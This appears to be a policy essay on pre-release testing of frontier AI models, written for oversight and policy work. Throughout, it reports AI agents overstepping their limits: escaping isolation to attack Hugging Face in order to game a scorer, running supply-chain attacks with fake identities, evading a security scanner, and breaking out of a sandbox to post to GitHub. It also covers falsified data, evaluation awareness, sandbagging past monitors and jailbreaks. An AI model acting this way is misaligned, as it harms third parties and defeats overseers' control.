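### Attacks on the safeguards, the report and the repair

After measuring what the model can do, testers try to get past the protections around it. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. Its specialists then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using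 and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

A tester who had stopped after the first analysis would have reported two harmless bugs. The time testers spend on an attack is therefore part of the result. By December 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. Over several generations of models, though, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, which is a real improvement in safety.

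The testers then write up their findings, usually under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

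A repair needs a new test, because it may stop only the attack that the testers reported. OpenAI tries old jailbreaks against each new model. For GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in the standard jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train the model, so Astra couldn't pass just by learning the known attacks. Resistance to jailbreaks can also weaken from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that two months later OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting jailbreaks in some respects, and adjusted which requests the model would refuse.

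### How long real tests take

Recent tests of finished models have lasted days. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy" from 10 to 13 November. In July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts in four days, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations during the test.

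A few days is a short time to test a model that works slowly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on "Zero Energy" took 42.6 hours or more. Testers can run many copies at once, but in three days they have little time to study a two-day attempt, change the set-up and try again.

Developers also need time to fix any flaws a test finds. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This was four days after AISI's test ended and two weeks before the public learned the result. If AISI had found a serious flaw on the last day of testing, OpenAI would have had to fix it and have the fix checked within those four days, or delay the launch.

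The 30 days in the president's June order and in Gottheimer's bill would therefore be long by current standards. Testers would have time to run their existing tests, and probably to repeat some after a repair, but not to build a test like "Zero Energy" for an ability that nobody had expected. Governments would have to fund that work in advance, whether or not there was a model to test.

### How many attempts are enough

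In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 in April (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled in a month.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 it runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, and for 6 in 10 from about 26 to 88 per cent. Both ranges include 45 per cent, so both versions could have had that true success rate. Ranges can overlap even when two versions differ, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 37 per cent chance that two equally good versions would produce results at least this far apart.

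The newer version was probably better, because it also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to be fairly sure of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent. At $85 each, the 80 attempts would cost $6,800. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, so a law could reasonably set a minimum number of attempts.

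It is much harder to rule out a rare failure. Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still fits the result at the 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good when n is above about 30. After 300 clean runs, p could still be 1 per cent, so the model could fail 100,000 times in ten million customer sessions.

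| Clean runs | Highest failure rate that still fits | Failures at that rate in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The third row of the table matches a real test, in which Apollo put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated research project and checked whether it falsified data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Few outside evaluators have published samples of this size, but even zero failures in 20,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of 0.015 per cent.

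Testers can do that many runs of short, cheap tests, but not of long attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on "Zero Energy" cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and three million would cost about $500 million.

The formula also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of how people will use the model. If testers run the same scenario 300 times, they learn little about how the model behaves in others. Attackers make the sample even less representative, because they look for unusual requests that make a model fail and then repeat them. A jailbreak that a random user would find once in a billion sessions could work almost every time for someone who had read about it online.

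### Models that recognise the test

More runs won't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The ability to detect a test is called evaluation awareness, and AISI encountered it when testing whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions.

AISI gave the model hard hacking exercises in a simulation where previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model was supposed to attack only the listed targets. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder hides malicious code in software that other people will install. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk.

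GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

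The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran each model equally often, 48 is the smallest number of runs that gives both percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, two models equally likely to attack would differ by this much less than 1 per cent of the time.

The wording of the instructions mattered a lot, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what seems to be an earlier round of the same test, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500. A developer could fairly say that clear instructions nearly solve the problem, and a critic could reply that real users often give vague ones.

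GPT-6 Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. Such awareness can make a test overstate the danger, if a model attacks only because it has worked out that the targets are fake, or understate it, if a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is grading it. AISI couldn't tell how much awareness had influenced Astra's actions. It noted that in some earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they exceeded their instructions.

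Test awareness appears to be growing. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At GPT-6 Astra's maximum setting the figure was 50.6 per cent. OpenAI measured lower rates when it replayed tasks from its own staff's work, which look less like tests. The rates were 9.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

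Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. If its true failure rate is p, testers will observe a rate of only (1 − a) × p. If a were 50.6 per cent, Apollo's rate of 0.17 per cent for falsified data would correspond to a true rate of about 0.34 per cent, which is still low. But if a were 99 per cent, the true rate would be 100 times the observed one. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the failure.

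Nobody knows the value of a, because testers can count only the cases in which the model writes down its suspicion. OpenAI tried to allow for this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed tasks, by removing the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious problems, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out unstated awareness, which thezvi argues GPT-6 Astra already had.

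A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. This doesn't show that the model would underperform without being told to, but testers can no longer assume they would notice if a model did.

Because GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was so short, Apollo reasonably didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned, or that it wasn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same test, so Astra looked much better than Sol on that measure, but it looked considerably worse on AISI's supply-chain test. A law that let the developer choose which of these results to publish would let it decide whether Astra appeared better or worse than Sol.

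### Why testing is still worth doing

These objections mostly weaken results that show no danger. A danger that testers do find is real even if the sample was small and the elicitation poor. AISI needed only 3 successes in 10 attempts to show that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network by itself. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at a 30 per cent success rate he would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. After "Zero Energy", the National Cyber Security Centre could tell British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix a vulnerability that criminals might have found.

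METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and hid its misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more if a future model seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is plausible, but it puts developers in an awkward position, since a real improvement in a model's conduct could look the same as better concealment. METR says that testers can't distinguish the two with a pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

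Monitoring after release makes up for part of what a test misses, because it covers many more sessions. If a model fails once in 100,000 sessions, the failure has a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 300 runs. In ten million real sessions it would occur about 100 times, and a monitor that caught only half of those would still give the developer about 50 cases to study. Monitoring also covers real use, which avoids the problem of an artificial setting. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves software tools.

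Monitors find a failure only once it has begun. Many also read the model's reasoning, which the model may be able to control. GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one comparison followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret sabotage in a copy of the company's systems, a specialised monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught almost every attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable at recognising which cases were urgent enough to alert the security team.

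Monitoring also works only while the developer runs the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model or stolen the weights of a closed one, the developer can't see what they do with it, and people will learn what the tests missed only from the harm it causes.

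## Who should do the testing, and who should pay for it?

The main candidates for testing are a government tester, licensed private verifiers, an industry-funded standards body, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Governments can pass laws to stop a release, and they have classified knowledge that helps in testing whether a model could help someone build weapons, but they have trouble keeping enough skilled testers. Private evaluators have many of the needed skills, but they usually see a model only if its developer agrees, and some take money from the company they test. None of the candidates yet combines skill, access, independent funding and the power to act on a bad result.

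### Government testers

CAISI, the NSA and Britain's AISI can draw on information that private testers lack, such as a hostile state's hacking methods or the steps at which past weapons programmes failed. Taxpayers fund all three, so a developer can't cut their income after a bad report.

Governments have their own interests, though. Marcus worries about conflicts of interest because the US government has considered taking a stake in AI companies. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a finding that a model is very good at hacking could give the agency reason to restrict the model or to want it for its own use.

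The dismissal and stop-work order at CAISI that Dean Ball described would also make it hard to keep skilled testers, because people who can earn more at an AI company have little reason to put up with that.

### Whether the government's tester could block a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the government to test models before release, but they disagree about what should follow a bad result. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The law would copy the provisions that the California, New York and Illinois laws share, override state laws on the same risks, and make CAISI the government's main evaluator. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

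Unlike the president's order, the blueprint would require a government test before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) commentary on each of the blueprint's provisions for the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic instead wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and wants it to have statutory power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

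Suppose CAISI finds that Northlight's model Lumen can shut down a water utility. Under OpenAI's blueprint, Northlight could still release Lumen, and its main risk would be lawsuits if someone used the model that way. Khan points out that the blueprint states the principle of liability for severe harm but doesn't turn it into a workable rule, so nobody can say how much the threat of lawsuits would deter Northlight. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could keep Lumen off the market until Northlight fixed the problem.

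The best argument for OpenAI's version is that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", and there are no accepted tests for loss of control. An official with the power to block models but no clear standard could stop almost any of them, as Anthropic found in June. But this is mainly a reason to limit the power to dangers that testers can demonstrate and to give developers a quick appeal, and only a weak reason to leave the decision to a company that loses money with every day of delay.

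### Licensed private verifiers

A regulator could license private organisations to assess developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball proposes a network of private verifiers and names METR and Apollo Research as early examples. He argues that a single licensing body could not cover every risk of such a general technology and would face political pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents. Private verifiers could specialise and pay higher salaries than a government.

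A developer that chooses its own verifier can choose a lenient one. Suppose three licensed firms offer to assess Northlight for the same fee. One has told half its clients to delay a release, and the other two have never done so. Northlight can get an easy assessment without bribing anyone by hiring one of the lenient firms, and the strict firm will learn that strictness loses it business. A regulator could revoke a lax firm's licence, but it would first have to notice the poor work.

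The regulator could remove much of this incentive by assigning the verifiers and collecting the fees itself. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the $100 million would pay for 200 evaluators at $500,000 each, including computing. The companies could afford this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or an average of at least $200 million a year.

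Khan thinks that because there are so few developers, government-run assessments might be faster to set up than a private market, and more independent. That depends on whether the government can hire the people it needs to run them.

### Demis Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body that would pool the industry's money. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund FINRA, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules.

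The AI companies would fund Hassabis's standards body, and the US government would back it. Its board would have a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from AI agents.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, they could become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Developers would also work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. TechCentral reports that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026 and hoped companies would see testing as a mark of prestige.

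The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Altman supported it even though the compulsory stage would go further than OpenAI's blueprint from the month before. Amodei agreed with the direction but still wanted a federal agency to have the power to block.

Pooled funding is better than letting each developer hire its own verifier, because no single company could punish the testers by taking its business elsewhere. But any company could stop submitting models during the voluntary stage. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, said that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

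Hassabis also does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the decision needed the industry's consent, the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. Congress could prevent this by setting a date in advance. A pass from the new body would not by itself bind the Commerce Department, so Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls if it wanted the body to replace the kind of order that took Fable 5 off the market.

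### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the newest arrangement. Amodei promised to admit them in September 2026, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun work inside the company. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

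Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to redact narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

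METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organisations and AISI among its donors. But the companies let METR use their models free of charge for its evaluations, research and engineering, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

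Social ties can bias testers, as money can. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The second objection is harder to answer, because METR could replace an employee who has a conflict of interest but can't give itself a legal right to continue the arrangement.

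Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence from the developer among an evaluator's needs. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the evaluation might not be.

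### What deep access has produced

Two reports that METR published on 5 November give some idea of what evaluators can do with unusual access. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team, in which METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. An outsider with access only to the finished models would have found it much harder to separate the causes of this faster improvement.

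METR was also willing to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable,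 but Anthropic could also use it to justify redacting evidence that embarrassed the company. A government body with the right to read the full report could judge whether the redactions were justified.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but their access is narrower. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

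Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves its staff, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

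thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, and OpenAI limits which employees the evaluators can talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has followed Anthropic part of the way, then, and it plans a broader project with Transluce in early 2027.

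### Boeing's inspectors

The FAA, which Anthropic uses as its example of how an AI regulator could work, has decades of experience with inspectors inside companies. It lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this programme, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing staff had wanted to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.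 A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure.

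A separate expert committee, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. Congress also kept delegation, but required the FAA to approve individual representatives and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

METR's staff are better placed than Boeing's representatives were, because Anthropic doesn't employ them or decide their promotions. The FAA could have refused to certify Boeing's plane, but that power was of little use because the people who knew about the danger didn't report it. METR may learn of a danger at Anthropic but can't stop a release. A law could require embedded evaluators to report serious dangers directly to a regulator that can block a release, and bar the developer from removing them for doing so.

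The table compares the arrangements as they exist or as their supporters propose them.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence of income | Power over release | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Strong on hacking and weapons, but CAISI has struggled to keep leaders and staff at work | Classified information; company secrets mostly by agreement | High, because taxpayers fund it | None from testing alone in the US or UK; Gottheimer's bill would let the NSA require changes | Days in recent tests; up to 30 days under the June order |
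| Licensed verifier chosen by the developer | Can specialise; quality may vary | A legal right to company information under the FRONTIER Act | Low, because the developer can hire another | None, but it can alert the government | No wait before release; reports at least every six months |
| Hassabis's standards body | Would have to recruit | Models that developers submit | Moderate, because the industry pays jointly | None at first; later, models must pass | Up to 30 days |
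| Embedded evaluators | Strong on models' behaviour and training | Nearly an employee's at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | High for METR, low for Accenture | None, but they can publish with redactions | Can start during training, before any release deadline |

### Too few evaluators

All these arrangements would compete for the same small group of people. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six for its project at OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

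One long test of an AI agent can produce 10 million tokens of text, or about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 62 working days to read it, and a team of six would need more than ten. Evaluators therefore have to let AI systems do most of the reading, and a system from the same developer may miss what the developer's own monitors missed.

Hiring more evaluators would also spread sensitive information more widely. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A law that gave evaluators deeper access would need to set security standards for them, which would make it harder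 for small organisations to take part.

Money can't fix the shortage quickly, because the methods are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support calling this work "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict on that question is partly opinion, so other researchers need to see the evidence.

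### Secret tests and published tests

This is a problem for classified government tests like those in the June order. If a secret test puts Lumen over the threshold, Northlight can't show that the testers made a mistake. AISI, for example, misconfigured a router in its "Zero Energy" test, and outsiders know this only because AISI said so.

But developers can train their models to pass a published test. A reader's comment under Marcus's post compares this with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and emitted less during them. Suppose a regulator publishes 200 questions about dangerous pathogens, and Northlight trains Lumen to refuse exactly those. Lumen might then answer 2 per cent of the published questions and 40 per cent of new ones that are just as dangerous. The regulator could discover this only by testing Lumen with unpublished questions.

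The regulator could publish the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the pass mark, and keep only the current questions secret. It could release old questions after replacing them, so that other scientists could check whether those questions had measured anything useful. Some tests would have to stay classified permanently, because the questions would help someone build a weapon. A developer whose model failed one of these tests could appeal to a panel of outside experts with security clearances, who could read the questions and the model's answers and order a new test if they found an error.

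## What can go wrong before a model is released?

A check at release can come too late, because a model can do harm while only its developer has it. Someone can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, it can attack other people's systems during training or testing, and it can help build a more dangerous successor. METR made this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), but still thought testing before release was probably necessary, though not enough. Apollo Research published a report on internal deployment in April 2025. Its main concerns were that a company would put a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) to work on AI research and lose control of it, and that a few people could gain great power without anyone outside noticing.

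These were mainly predictions at the time, but in 2026 models under test broke into the systems of real organisations in at least five incidents. The evidence for the other routes to harm is less direct.

### Weeks or months of private use

Each of these dangers grows with the time a model spends inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at weeks or months for the most advanced models. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and for 15 weeks before the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, so OpenAI had a testable version for at least that long. Another OpenAI model, built to work alone for long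 periods, produced a mathematical result that the company announced around May 2026. In late July the model was still available only inside the company.

Three models are too few for an average, but they show that a 30-day review ending at release would miss early internal access. Outside testers would have received Mythos Preview about 12 days after Anthropic's staff if the review had ended with the limited release to partners in April, and almost 11 weeks after them if it had ended with general release in June.

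### Theft and misuse by insiders

The risk of theft begins once a model's weights are worth stealing, which may be before training finishes. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or tell its staff to stop using it, but the weights remain in storage.

Suppose a regulator learns that Northlight's model Lumen can shut down a water utility, and forbids its release. The ban keeps customers from misusing Lumen, but the weights are still on the same servers with the same security. Anyone who stole them could use Lumen without the filters Northlight would have added for public release. To reduce this risk, an outsider would have to inspect Northlight's security before the training run. Testing Lumen early would help mainly by showing how strong that security had to be.

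Misuse by insiders is also hard to catch by testing the model. A Northlight executive with access to a helpful-only version of Lumen could use it to read a rival's email, and the customer version could still pass every test. Northlight could reduce this risk by logging all use of unrestricted versions and requiring a second person to approve it. METR also recommended much stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people to see such misuse.

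None of the 2026 incidents described below involved stolen weights or a malicious employee, so the case for early checks on these two routes rests on reasoning about what a thief or an insider could do. It has some indirect support from July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A human attacker with an equally capable model might have done the same.

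### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of OpenAI models working through a hacking test. The trouble had started two months earlier, during training.

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, in many cases without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that on 12 May one agent left a note for the others in a software store they all used. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

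More warnings followed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were passing messages through the store. The staff on call decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders handling the problem did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

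The agents had a new message board within about a day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and linked it to the break-in the next day.

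The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

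On 26 June, the day of GPT-5.6's restricted release, agents in OpenAI's hacking test gained administrator access to the software store. A model that OpenAI never planned to sell drove most of the attack, though copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Officials were concerned with who could use GPT-5.6, and a review of OpenAI's next release would not have covered the other model.

A few months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make the deployment hard to shut down. The July agents roughly fit that description. They spent days on a project that nobody had authorised, but inside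 a test that OpenAI had started, and their activity dropped after many of the runs ended. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

### Tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

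Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September, after a closer study, it concluded instead that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

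Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search went wrong, probably because the models seldom had the opportunity to do harm. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, the worst-performing model, Mythos 5, would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would do so about 30 per cent of the time.

Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. An outside tester might have thought of one, but would have had to do so before anyone knew it mattered.

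Both companies had switched off the safeguards they use for customers so they could measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says its own would have classified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A model can therefore be more dangerous during a test than after release.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gave models live internet access to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve with them. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' rates are hard to compare because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

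In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. Developers had already released both models after extensive testing, yet AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

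### A model that would not stop

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked alone for long periods. In an internal test, OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the test's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model's closed environment kept it from reaching GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted its results there.

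During limited internal use, OpenAI also saw failures that its existing tests had missed. In one case the model got round a security scanner that had blocked it, and explained that it was doing so. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then let some staff use the model again. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and those they missed were minor.

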